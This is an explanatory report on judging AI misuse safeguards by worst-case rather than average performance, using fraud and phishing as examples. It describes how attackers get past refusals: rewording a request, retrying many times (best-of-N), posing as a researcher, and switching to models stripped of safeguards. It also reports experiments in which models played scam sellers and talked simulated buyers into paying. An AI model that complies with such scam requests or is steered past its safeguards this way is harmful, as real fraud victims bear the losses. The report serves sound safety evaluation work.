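# Evaluating misuse safeguards against the most susceptible target rather than the average one

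## What does it mean to test a safeguard against the most susceptible target?

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop or hinder people from using an AI system to do harm. A company that offers such a system to the public may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its outputs, or close the accounts of users who break the rules. Evaluators mostly score these measures by an average, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Testing a safeguard against the most susceptible target means looking for the case where it is most likely to fail and measuring how much harm could result. That case may involve an oddly worded request that the model answers despite its training, or a person who tends to believe scam messages.

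If a model refuses 99% of requests for scam messages, a scammer who asks a hundred times, with small changes of wording, gets one message on average. One is enough, because copying it to 50,000 email addresses costs almost nothing. The 99% refusal rate is accurate, but it would be the same if the scammer threw the message away. How many people receive the message, how many believe it and how much they lose depend on what happens after the model answers.

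### From the attacker to the loss

An attacker asks an AI system for help, the system produces a message, the attacker delivers it, and a person reads it, acts on it and loses money. The AI company can intervene mainly at the start. After that, an email provider's spam filter, the reader's own doubts or a bank may stop the scam. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that a retired physician, aged 85, nearly lost money to a real phishing scam (a message that imitates a trusted sender), but the bank declined the transaction.

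An AI system can help with more than the message. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. But *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, notes that public harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with.

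A target is whatever the attacker aims an attempt at, and it changes over the course of a scam. While the scammer rewords a request to get past a refusal, the target is the AI system's safeguard, and once the scammer sends the resulting message, the target is a person. Finding a weak spot in one gives no information about the other, so a tester who discovers a jailbreak (an input that makes an AI system produce what its safeguards should have blocked) hasn't learned who would fall for the result. Heiding and Lermen tested both targets, trying 240 requests on six models and sending AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers.

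Different measures apply at different links:

| Measure | Meaning | Where in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of test requests that the AI system declines | Request to the AI system |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests on which a safeguard fails, with one attempt each unless a number is given | Request to the AI system |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful messages or conversations that a filter correctly flags | Message and delivery |
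| Attempt volume | Total number of attempts an attacker makes | Requests or deliveries |
| Exposure | Number of attempts that reach a given target in a given period | Mostly delivery |
| Susceptibility | Probability that one attempt of a given kind succeeds against a given target | AI system or person |

Susceptibility depends on both the target and the attempt. Someone who ignores a fake tax demand may answer a fake dating profile, and a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user poses as a university researcher.

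Refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Heiding and Lermen treat the attack success rate as the inverse of the refusal rate. This is reasonable for single requests if, as in their test, a reply that steers the user towards advice on avoiding scams counts as a refusal. But a model could reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing every request, including harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk, the model that best distinguished between the levels ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

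### Letters and conversations

How much a refusal protects people depends heavily on whether the attacker can reuse the output. A scam message can be sent to many people with little or no change. When Heiding and Lermen gave Meta's model a prompt that openly stated the goal of scamming people for money, one email it produced began with a blank for the recipient's name. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes how the company closed accounts that had produced short job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, that promised high pay for trivial tasks.

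When text can be reused, the number of people at risk hardly depends on the number of requests made to the AI system. Suppose the developer in the opening example raised the model's refusal rate from 99% to 99.9%. The scammer would have to ask about ten times as often to get the letter, which a program could easily do, and just as many people would then receive it. The scammer might also write the letter unaided or get it from another model, which is why NIST has developers compare the risk from a model with what attackers can already do without it.

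Safeguards that react to repetition may help more here than a higher refusal rate, because they make it harder to ask a thousand times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and uses identity checks to make a new one hard to open.

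A conversation has to be written anew for each person. In romance-baiting, scammers build an emotional bond with someone over weeks of messages before steering the person towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of such operations, most of them low-level workers and many of those survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but make contact and build trust. A model doing this work would have to write to every victim day after day, and it could refuse at any message. If it dropped out of half the conversations, the scammers would need human writers for that half. The refusal rate therefore affects the number of victims for conversations in a way that it doesn't for letters. However, a model has very little reason to refuse to write a friendly question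 about somebody's day.

Many scams use both kinds of output. OpenAI divides the usual scam into a "ping" (first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). The ping can be a copied text, but the later messages have to respond to a particular person. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on a network that used ChatGPT to translate and generate chats with its targets.

In a conversation, whether a model refuses also doesn't reliably show whether the target is protected. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for the delivery fee in advance, a common scam on buy-and-sell sites. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and the computing cost about 2.5 cents per payment.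 Of the 133 refusals, 120 came from xAI's Grok.

Two models that hardly ever refused had very different payment rates. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its 120 conversations, and the buyer paid in 102. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused three and warned the buyer in four, yet the buyer paid in only 25. In the other 88, Opus stayed in the role of seller but agreed to be paid on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing. The models' refusal rates, 0% and 2.5%, are nearly identical and miss most of what happened to the other party's money. Squire therefore recommends scoring that outcome. The experiment can't show how often real people would pay, and because each model played both sides, a low payment rate may partly reflect a wary buyer.

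### What an average can hide

An average over single attempts doesn't account for how many attempts an attacker will make. Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute graded fourteen models' answers to sequences of requests for help with romance scams, impersonating company bosses and identity theft. In 88.5% of cases the model refused or gave nothing usable in an attack, while 5.6% of answers contained material ready for immediate use. The researchers conclude that current models give criminals little practical help unless the criminals use advanced jailbreaks. That fairly describes the typical answer, but a scammer who needs only one template and can keep asking cares more about the 5.6%, or about one answer in eighteen.

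The number of attempts also matters at the other end of the chain. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated fraud on a social platform, from public lure to private chat to money transfer. One model, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in 60.2% of its conversations, about the same rate as another model in the test. But it had far more impact on the simulated population as a whole (41%) because it exposed more people to its scams, spreading them in public areas and using accomplices to make them more visible.

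An average also hides differences between targets. In Squire's experiment, buyers paid in 75% of the conversations run by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. The credulous, cautious and "progressive" buyers (the last wanted a delivery date and steady terms) paid every time, and the guarded buyer never did. The average was 75% because the experiment tested the four types in equal numbers.

Safeguards can be just as uneven. Gressel and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, on 250 synthetic dialogues for each of several kinds of scam. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, 75.6% of the e-commerce scams and 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues. The romance-baiting flags were all false alarms about innocent remarks, so the true detection rate for that kind was zero. The average across the three kinds is a little under 60%, which does not match the rate for any of them.

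This unevenness matters more because attackers can choose their targets, whereas an average reflects the evaluator's choice of cases. A scammer who learns that the filter misses romance-baiting has every reason to specialise in it. Attackers can also choose which model to use. The models that Mai and colleagues tested included two that others had modified to remove their safeguards, and these gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers, four times the overall figure. Scammers choose people as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that often targeted American men in their forties in medical professions by replying to their posts about golf. How much this raises scammers' success rate depends on what they can find out, and one who can't tell guarded buyers from credulous ones will succeed at close to the average rate.

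A safeguard can also improve on average while its weakest points barely change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers have made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate and worst-case robustness has improved slowly.

### When one success is enough

For some harms, a single success is enough to cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues consider an inexperienced person who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI system's help. In that case, the developer wants to know whether anyone will get past the safeguards at all, and how much time and effort the safeguards add. Fraud can work the same way on a smaller scale. Someone who impersonates a chief executive to steal a company's money needs only one employee to make the transfer, and the other employees' good sense doesn't help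 after that.

Most consumer fraud is different, because the harm adds up victim by victim. Stopping half of the payments prevents real losses even if the scam goes on, so an average can be the right measure. If a scammer writes to people at random and each victim loses the same sum, the average susceptibility and the number of messages are enough to forecast the total loss. The average does not show whether the losses are spread across many people or fall repeatedly on the same few.

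A scammer may need to get past an AI system's safeguard only once to produce a scam letter, and the losses then accumulate among the people who receive it. A single score for the safeguard would have to cover both the system and the recipients, although testing the system requires searching for its weakest point and measuring the harm to recipients requires counting victims and their losses.

Current guidance deals mostly with the AI system itself. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* ask developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, gather evidence that they do so, and reassess them regularly. NIST's draft adds that developers should consider how many malicious actors there may be and match the resources of their red team (people or programs that attack a system to find its failures) to those of a real attacker. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for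 Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, and asks developers to report how easily attackers can bypass them and whether they are adequate in each major deployment of a model.

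## How likely is at least one victim, and when do differences between people matter?

If a model refuses 99% of requests for a scam letter, a scammer who asks a hundred times gets one letter on average, but may get none. The probability that all hundred requests fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of getting at least one letter is about 63%.

The same calculation works for people who receive the letter. Write p for the susceptibility of a target and n for the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

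chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of successes is n × p. The chance of at least one success reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The scammer needs 299 requests at a refusal rate of 99%, and 2,995 at a refusal rate of 99.9%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to AI safeguards in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, without any jailbreak. An automated judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It found no successes with one answer per request, but with a hundred answers per request, it found at least one success for half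 of the requests.

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred harmless answers is 63%. When Nguyen and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, all 50 requests appeared to get through, but some of the answers were incoherent. In an informal reading by hand, about 42% did get through.

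People in computer security have long done this calculation for phishing emails. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013) used data from test campaigns to estimate that three emails give an attacker a better than even chance of at least one click, six give about an 80% chance, and ten nearly guarantee one. A click probability of roughly 23.5% per email reproduces those figures.

Click rates in more recent tests are much lower. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated emails and 2% for simulations by phone, a difference that Verizon (2026) puts at 40%. At 1.4%, an even chance of at least one click takes 50 emails instead of three, and a 95% chance takes 213. The two sets of tests may differ in too many ways to show a trend, and the formula needs a mean, not a median. After a click,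 as Verizon pointed out in 2013, the attacker's software must still find a weakness, install itself and connect back to the attacker, so p has to be the probability of the event that does the harm.

### After the first victim

Suppose that in a simplified, invented population, 99% of people are ordinary and have a 0.1% chance of falling for a certain scam message, while 1% are susceptible and have a 20% chance. The mean susceptibility is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, or about 0.3%.

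Suppose a scammer sends one message to each of n randomly chosen people, and a better safeguard, such as a warning next to the message, would halve everyone's susceptibility.

| Messages | Chance of at least one victim | Expected victims | Chance with the better safeguard | Expected victims with the better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.9% | 0.3 | 13.9% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 3 | 77.6% | 1.5 |
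| 5,000 | over 99.99% | 15 | 99.9% | 7.5 |
| 50,000 | almost exactly 100% | 150 | almost exactly 100% | 75 |

At 50,000 messages, the safeguard spares about 75 people, but the chance of at least one victim doesn't visibly change. An evaluator who reported only that chance would conclude that the safeguard does nothing. This measure is still useful when a single success causes most of the harm. For ordinary consumer fraud, it stops being informative after a few thousand messages, and the expected number of victims and expected losses are more useful.

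### One message to each person

If everyone receives the same number of attempts, average susceptibility gives the right expected number of successes, however unevenly susceptibility is spread. The average is misleading when attackers pick out susceptible people, when susceptible people lose more from each successful attempt, or when a test sample contains too few of them.

When a scammer sends one message to each of 1,000 people drawn at random, differences in susceptibility across the population do not affect the chance of at least one victim. Before the scammer knows anything about them, each person drawn has a 0.00299 chance of falling for the message. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of no victims, equals the product of the expected values, which is (1 − mean)^n. The chance of at least one victim is therefore 95.0%, the same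 as if all 1,000 people had a susceptibility of 0.00299. The chances of exactly two victims, or exactly ten, are also the same.

Differences between people do change who the victims are. Of the 2.99 victims the scammer can expect, two come from the ten or so susceptible people on the list and about one comes from the other 990.

The chance of at least one victim is slightly higher when the makeup of the group is fixed. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom exactly ten are susceptible, and each employee gets one message. The chance that nobody falls for it is 0.999^990 × 0.8^10, or 4.0%, so the chance of at least one victim is 96.0% instead of 95.0%. The increase follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: a product of unequal positive numbers is smaller than the product of as many equal numbers with the same average. For example, if two people have susceptibilities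 of 10% and 30%, the chance that both resist is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, compared with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if both were at 20%.

The random list doesn't show this increase because the number of susceptible people on it varies. A list with five gives an 88% chance of a victim, and one with fifteen gives a 99% chance. Lists with few susceptible people lower the chance more than lists with many raise it, and averaged over all possible lists, this exactly cancels the increase.

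The increase can be large when a group is small and someone in it is almost sure to give in. If one of ten employees always complies and the other nine never do, the mean is 10%, and the formula with the mean gives a 65% chance of a victim, although the true chance is 100%. A company that knows its staff, or a developer with a fixed list of test requests, should therefore use the individual probabilities instead of the mean where it has them.

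Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for AI systems. They give each request an elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If each of n requests is answered once, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which they call the aggregate risk. They note that the requests with the highest probabilities often account for much of this risk. Likewise, the invented company's ten susceptible employees alone give the scammer an 89% chance of at least one victim, while the other 990 together give 63%.

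### A hundred messages to the same people

Scammers often try the same people again. Suppose that everyone in the invented population receives 100 messages and that susceptibility stays constant, even after a message succeeds. An ordinary person falls for at least one message with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, and a susceptible person is practically certain to fall for at least one. Overall, 10.4% of people become victims (0.99 × 9.5% + 0.01 × 100%). If everyone had the mean susceptibility, 25.9% would become victims.

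| Messages to each person | Share who become victims, two types | Share who become victims, all alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 10.4% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.6% | 95.0% |

In both populations, 100,000 messages to 1,000 people produce 299 successes on average. If everyone is equally susceptible, these successes are spread across 259 people, most of whom pay once. If there are two types of people, about 200 of the successes come from the ten susceptible people, who pay about 20 times each. The mean therefore overstates the number of victims and does not measure how often the same person pays.

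The general reason is Jensen's inequality. The chance of resisting N attempts, (1 − p)^N, curves upwards in p, so its average across people is at least as large as its value at the average p. A mixed population therefore always contains more people who resist every attempt than a uniform population with the same mean p.

As the messages continue, the share of remaining people who succumb to each one falls because the more susceptible people have already dropped out, not because anyone becomes more careful. On the first message, 0.30% of people succumb. Among those who resisted the first ten, 0.12% succumb to the eleventh. After twenty, most of the susceptible people have succumbed, and the rate among the rest is down to 0.10%, the susceptibility of an ordinary person.

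Demographers know this effect from studying death rates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, an inborn or lasting tendency to die sooner than others of the same age. Frail people die earlier, so the survivors at each age are hardier on average. Standard methods that ignore this underestimate how fast individuals age. Their calculations with Swedish data suggested the error may be important, especially in old age.

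Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show how easily differences between individuals can mislead an observer. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, but this may only mean that some had reformed and others had not, while the risk within each group stayed constant. In one calculation, 80% of a population has a risk of 0.06 per period and the rest have a risk of 0.01. The observed rate falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 by period 75. In their imagined market, the price of tomatoes drops during the day because customers buy the best ones first, although no tomato loses its flavour.

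The size of the effect depends on the variance of susceptibility, which measures how widely it is spread around its mean. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the rule that the change in a population's death rate equals the average change in individual rates minus the variance of those rates. For separate messages, the variance has to be divided by one minus the mean. In the invented population, individual susceptibility doesn't change and has a variance of 0.00039, so the success rate among people who haven't yet paid falls from 0.299% on the first message to 0.260% on the second.

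Differences in susceptibility can distort tests of a safeguard. Suppose a company sends its staff a fake phishing email every month and reports the click rate among employees who have never clicked. That rate will fall even if the staff learn nothing, because the most susceptible employees tend to click first and drop out of the count. Keeping everyone in the count removes this error.

A working safeguard can even appear to fail. Suppose two towns have the invented mix of people, and a warning system in one town halves everyone's susceptibility to the first ten messages, then breaks down. On the eleventh message, the success rate among people who have not yet paid is 0.17% in the town with warnings and 0.12% in the other. The rate is higher because the warnings kept more of the susceptible people from paying earlier, so more of them can still be deceived. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same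 pattern in medicine, where better survival among the young can raise death rates among the old.

In tests of AI systems, success also grows more slowly with repeated attempts than equal odds would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Equal and independent odds of 4.7% would have given 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Differences in difficulty between the test cases would explain the gap, but so would similar attempts failing together.

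### Susceptibility by degrees

Susceptibility probably varies by degrees, although assuming two types of people simplifies the arithmetic. The beta distribution describes this variation with two positive numbers, α and β. Its density for p between 0 and 1 is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α / (α + β). When α is well below 1, a large part of the population has a susceptibility close to zero.

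Its main advantage here is a simple rule for repeated attempts. Among people who have resisted j attempts, the next one succeeds with probability α / (α + β + j). This falls as j grows, which is the frailty effect in a single expression. Multiplying the chances of resisting each attempt in turn gives the share of people who resist all N:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

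Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this result to jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their "population" consists of harmful requests, and p is the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer to a given request. They write the product as Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the product is close to a constant times N^(−α), so α determines how quickly the resistant share shrinks. Ten times as many attempts reduce that share to about a tenth if α = 1, but only to about half if α = 0.3.

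The next table compares four populations, each with a mean susceptibility of 0.00299. The first beta distribution has mild variation, and the second has the same variance as the two-type population.

| Population | Victims after 100 messages each | Victims after 1,000 messages each |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 333 | 23.1% | 75.0% |
| Two types | 10.4% | 63.6% |
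| Beta, α = 0.02, β = 6.6 | 5.5% | 9.6% |

The last two rows have the same mean and variance, but after 1,000 messages the two-type population has more than six times as many victims as the beta population. Even the most resistant people in the two-type population have a susceptibility of 0.1%, so repeated messages eventually succeed, while most people in the beta population have a susceptibility so close to zero that even 1,000 messages rarely succeed. To predict the effect of many attempts, an evaluator therefore has to know about the least susceptible people as well as the most susceptible. Whether a beta distribution fits actual attacks on AI models has to be measured.

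Variation can also reverse a ranking. A second population in which everyone has a susceptibility of 0.2% would have fewer victims than the two-type population after one message (0.2% against 0.3%) but more after a hundred (18% against 10%). Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two ways of attacking OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes small changes to the text of a request had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one attempt, but a higher one by fifteen. Someone who compared the two at one attempt would have misjudged which was the greater danger to that model.

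### When the attacker chooses

A scammer who messages people at random needs about 1,000 messages for a 95% chance of at least one victim. A scammer who can identify the susceptible 1% and messages only them needs 14, because the chance that all 14 messages fail is 0.8^14, or about 4%.

Identification doesn't have to be perfect to help:

| Who receives the messages | Success rate per message | Messages for a 95% chance of a victim |
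|---|---|---|
| People drawn at random | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| A list on which 10% are susceptible | 2.1% | 142 |
| A list on which half are susceptible | 10.1% | 29 |
| Only susceptible people | 20% | 14 |

The formula for at least one success still holds in every row, but the value of p changes because it must be the mean among the people the scammer contacts. An evaluator who doesn't know how well scammers can choose targets might report the mean of the worst share, which is the average susceptibility among the most susceptible 1% or 10% of people. In the invented population, these figures are 20% and 2.1%. They apply to a scammer who can find exactly those people and are upper limits for anyone who can't.

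Unequal exposure has a similar effect even if nobody makes an all-or-nothing choice. If each susceptible person receives ten times as many messages as an ordinary person, about 9% of all messages reach susceptible people. The success rate per message rises to 1.9%, more than six times the population mean.

A scammer can also find susceptible people without any prior information, by keeping a record of who paid. About two thirds of those who fall for a first random message are susceptible, since susceptible people account for 0.002 of the mean success rate of 0.00299. If the scammer writes again to everyone who paid, the success rate is 13.4%, or 45 times the rate on the first round. Sending one more message to each of 21 people on the record gives a 95% chance of at least one more payment.

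Vaupel and Missov state the general rule in terms of mortality. The average frailty of people who die at a given age is the average frailty of everyone alive at that age, multiplied by one plus the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean). In the invented population, this multiplier is about 45. Variation therefore makes the second round of messages far more profitable, although it made no difference to the first round of random messages.

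### When the losses differ

Multiplying the mean susceptibility by the average loss underestimates expected losses when more susceptible people also lose more each time a scam succeeds. Suppose 99% of people have a 0.1% chance of falling for a scam message and lose $500 if they do, while the other 1% have a 20% chance and lose $5,000. The mean susceptibility is 0.299% and the average loss if scammed is $545, so the forecast is $1.63 per message. The actual expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 × $500 + 0.01 × 0.2 × $5,000, or about $10.50 per message.

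The missing amount is the covariance between susceptibility and loss, a measure of how much the two rise together. An evaluator can avoid the error by using the average loss among actual victims, here $3,510, because susceptible people already make up two thirds of that group. This works only if recorded victims resemble those who never come forward.

Unequal losses also affect how safeguards compare. A warning that halves the susceptibility of ordinary people but doesn't help susceptible people lowers mean susceptibility by 17% and losses by only 2%. One that works only for susceptible people lowers the mean by 33% and losses by 48%. The second warning prevents twice as many people from becoming victims but saves about twenty times as much money, so counting only victims would understate its advantage.

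### What a small sample leaves out

The result for random messages depends on the true mean, which a test may not find. In the invented population, 1% of people account for two thirds of the mean. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and even endless testing of such a sample would give a susceptibility of 0.1%, a third of the correct value. If the tester sends only one message to each of 100 randomly chosen people, there is a 74% chance of no victims. A scammer who sent the same message to 50,000 people could still expect 150 victims.

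A larger random sample would solve this problem, but it wouldn't correct for people who decline to take part. If susceptible people are half as likely as others to volunteer for a study, the measured mean will be about 0.2% instead of 0.3%, however many volunteers the study recruits. Similarly, making a test of an AI system larger doesn't correct for leaving out the kinds of request on which the system's safeguard is weakest.

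Jones and colleagues point out that a test can miss a failure just because it is much smaller than deployment, even when its requests come from the same source as the real ones. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions a day. A request too rare to appear in the test can still arrive many times in a day.

### When attempts fail together

All the chances of at least one success given so far assume that the attempts are independent. Copies of one scam letter often break this assumption, because a filter that recognises the letter can block every copy. For example, two filters might each stop 90% of messages on average. The first judges each copy separately and lets one in ten through. The second uses a single rule that blocks every copy of nine scam letters in ten and misses every copy of the tenth.

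If a scammer sends one letter to 1,000 random people, the expected number of victims is 0.3 with either filter, because expected counts add up whether or not the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one victim is 26% with the filter that judges copies separately and 9.5% with the single rule. But when the single rule misses a letter, about three people fall for it. At 50,000 copies, the filter that judges copies separately allows about 15 victims per campaign, while the single rule prevents all harm in nine out of ten campaigns and allows about 150 victims in the other.

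The single rule's advantage shrinks if the scammer varies the wording. If the scammer splits the 1,000 messages into ten different letters, each sent to 100 people, and the rule has a separate 90% chance of catching each letter, the expected number of victims is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one victim rises from 9.5% to 23%. A test that uses a single letter can't reliably distinguish the two filters, even with thousands of copies, because the copies may amount to one observation of the rule.

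The outcomes of attempts on different people can depend on one another too. A victim who warns the neighbours makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, while a scammer who takes over a victim's email account may have better odds with the next person.

When an attacker learns from failures, p changes between attempts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simple formula may not describe such adaptive attacks. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. Ten attempts then have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with less than 10% if the attacker learns nothing.

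## How unequal are people in their susceptibility to fraud?

In the invented population, 1% of people made up two thirds of the victims of a single message. Real differences between people are harder to measure, because a scam usually leaves a record only when it succeeds. The largest body of evidence comes from scammers' own files.

The US Postal Inspection Service seized customer databases from four mail-fraud businesses. Two sold fake psychic readings, and two promised sweepstakes or lottery prizes for a fee. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, linked names and addresses across the databases, which cover 1999 to 2018, and found 1,383,755 American victims, who had made 11,870,085 payments totaling $347 million.

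Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) found in *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat Mail Fraud* that about 62% of the mail fraud victims they studied paid more than once. Chronic victims, who paid more than 20 times, made up 8.8% of the victims but supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue.

| Payments by one victim | Share of victims | Average number of payments | Average total loss | Share of revenue |
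|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 1 | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | about 53% | about 6 | about $160 | about 35% |
| More than 20 | 8.8% | 59 | $1,771 | 62% |

Chronic victims lost 80 times as much as people who paid once, mainly because they paid more often. The average payment to a sweepstakes scam was $24 the first time and $25 after the twentieth. Payments to the psychics rose from $20 the first time to $32 the second, but only to about $37 after many more payments.

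Chance alone would produce some spread, even among identical people. If payments had come in at random and at the same rate for every victim, about 0.2% of victims would have paid exactly once and about 300 would have paid more than 20 times. In fact, 38% paid once and about 122,000 paid more than 20 times. Errors in linking the records can't explain a gap that large. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 0.4% of their victim identities combined different people's records. They also left out 2.8 million payments they couldn't link to anyone.

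Many of the same households kept sending money to suspected scammers after the four businesses had closed. For a later trial of warning letters, postal inspectors collected the return addresses from envelopes carrying payments to suspected scammers. Of 2,857 different addresses, 2,000 were already in the seized databases, although those databases contain only about one name for every 190 American adults.

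### The letters that nobody answered

The databases record payments but not the letters that people threw away, so they can't separate susceptibility from exposure. A person's number of payments is roughly the product of the two. If two people each pay in response to one letter in ten, the one who receives 600 letters will pay about 60 times and the one who receives ten will pay about once. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) raises the possibility that older people paid more often partly because they got more letters.

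Exposure almost certainly differed, since scammers trade lists of people who have paid. This also makes the trial of warning letters harder to interpret. Among households that received no warning, 32% of those in the old databases paid a scammer again within four months, compared with 9% of those that inspectors had seen only once. The first group may have been more susceptible, or more scammers may have had their addresses.

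Payments also became more frequent as victims made more of them. On average, 201 days passed between the first and second payments, but only 20 days between payments after the twentieth. Victims could have formed a habit, scammers could have written to them more often, or this could be another case of the frailty effect. The 201-day average includes everyone who paid at least twice, while the 20-day average includes only chronic victims, and a person who makes 59 payments in a few years must have short gaps between them. The average gap would therefore shrink even if each person paid at a steady rate.

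Only 10% of the victims paid both a psychic and a sweepstakes business. Perhaps people who believe in one kind of offer tend to doubt the other, but the businesses may also have written to different people. The databases don't record unanswered letters, so they can't show which explanation is right either.

### How often does a contact succeed?

A survey can include people who never paid a scammer. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. About 6% said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, and 41% said they had encountered at least one scam attempt a day.

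These two figures give a rough ceiling on the average success rate per contact. If 41% of adults received one attempt a day and the rest received none, the average adult received about 150 attempts in the year (0.41 × 365). If each victim fell for one scam, there were 0.06 successes per adult. Dividing 0.06 by 150 gives 0.0004, or one success in 2,500 contacts. The mean susceptibility in the invented population, 0.3%, is about seven times as high.

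The true rate is probably lower, because many people in the 41% must have received several attempts a day and most of the others received some. People also fail to recognise some attempts. And 17% of the scams that respondents described started with a purchase on a website rather than with contact from the scammer.

Correcting other errors would raise the rate. Gallup counted victims rather than successful scams, so if each victim fell for two, the ceiling would be one in 1,250. Some respondents may have forgotten or concealed a loss, and some may have mistaken ordinary advertising for attempted fraud.

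The average could be one in 2,500 whether everyone is equally susceptible or a few people fall for scams very often. Gallup's figures on repeated losses suggest some inequality. About 24% of adults said they had lost money to a scam as adults, and 10% said it had happened more than once. If everyone ran the same risk, only about 3% would have lost money more than once. Older adults have had more years to encounter scammers, but if adult ages were spread evenly over 65 years, this would raise the figure only to about 4%. Differences in susceptibility, in exposure or in what people remember may explain the rest of the gap.

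Losses in Gallup's survey were far more unequal than the number of scams. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. The middle half of losses ranged from $125 to $2,000, so the largest quarter must account for at least 88% of the money. The mean is uncertain (95% confidence interval $2,487 to $10,072), but even at the bottom of that range the share would be at least 74%. Chronic victims of mail fraud, by contrast, lost their money in many payments of about the same size. A safeguard that spots repeated small payments would do little against the few very large losses that made up most of the money in Gallup's survey.

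### Clicks at work

Employers who send fake phishing emails to their staff know who received each message, including the people who ignored it. Their data therefore avoid the main weakness of the mail-fraud records, although a click is much less serious than a payment.

*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that reached 19,341 employees at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't.

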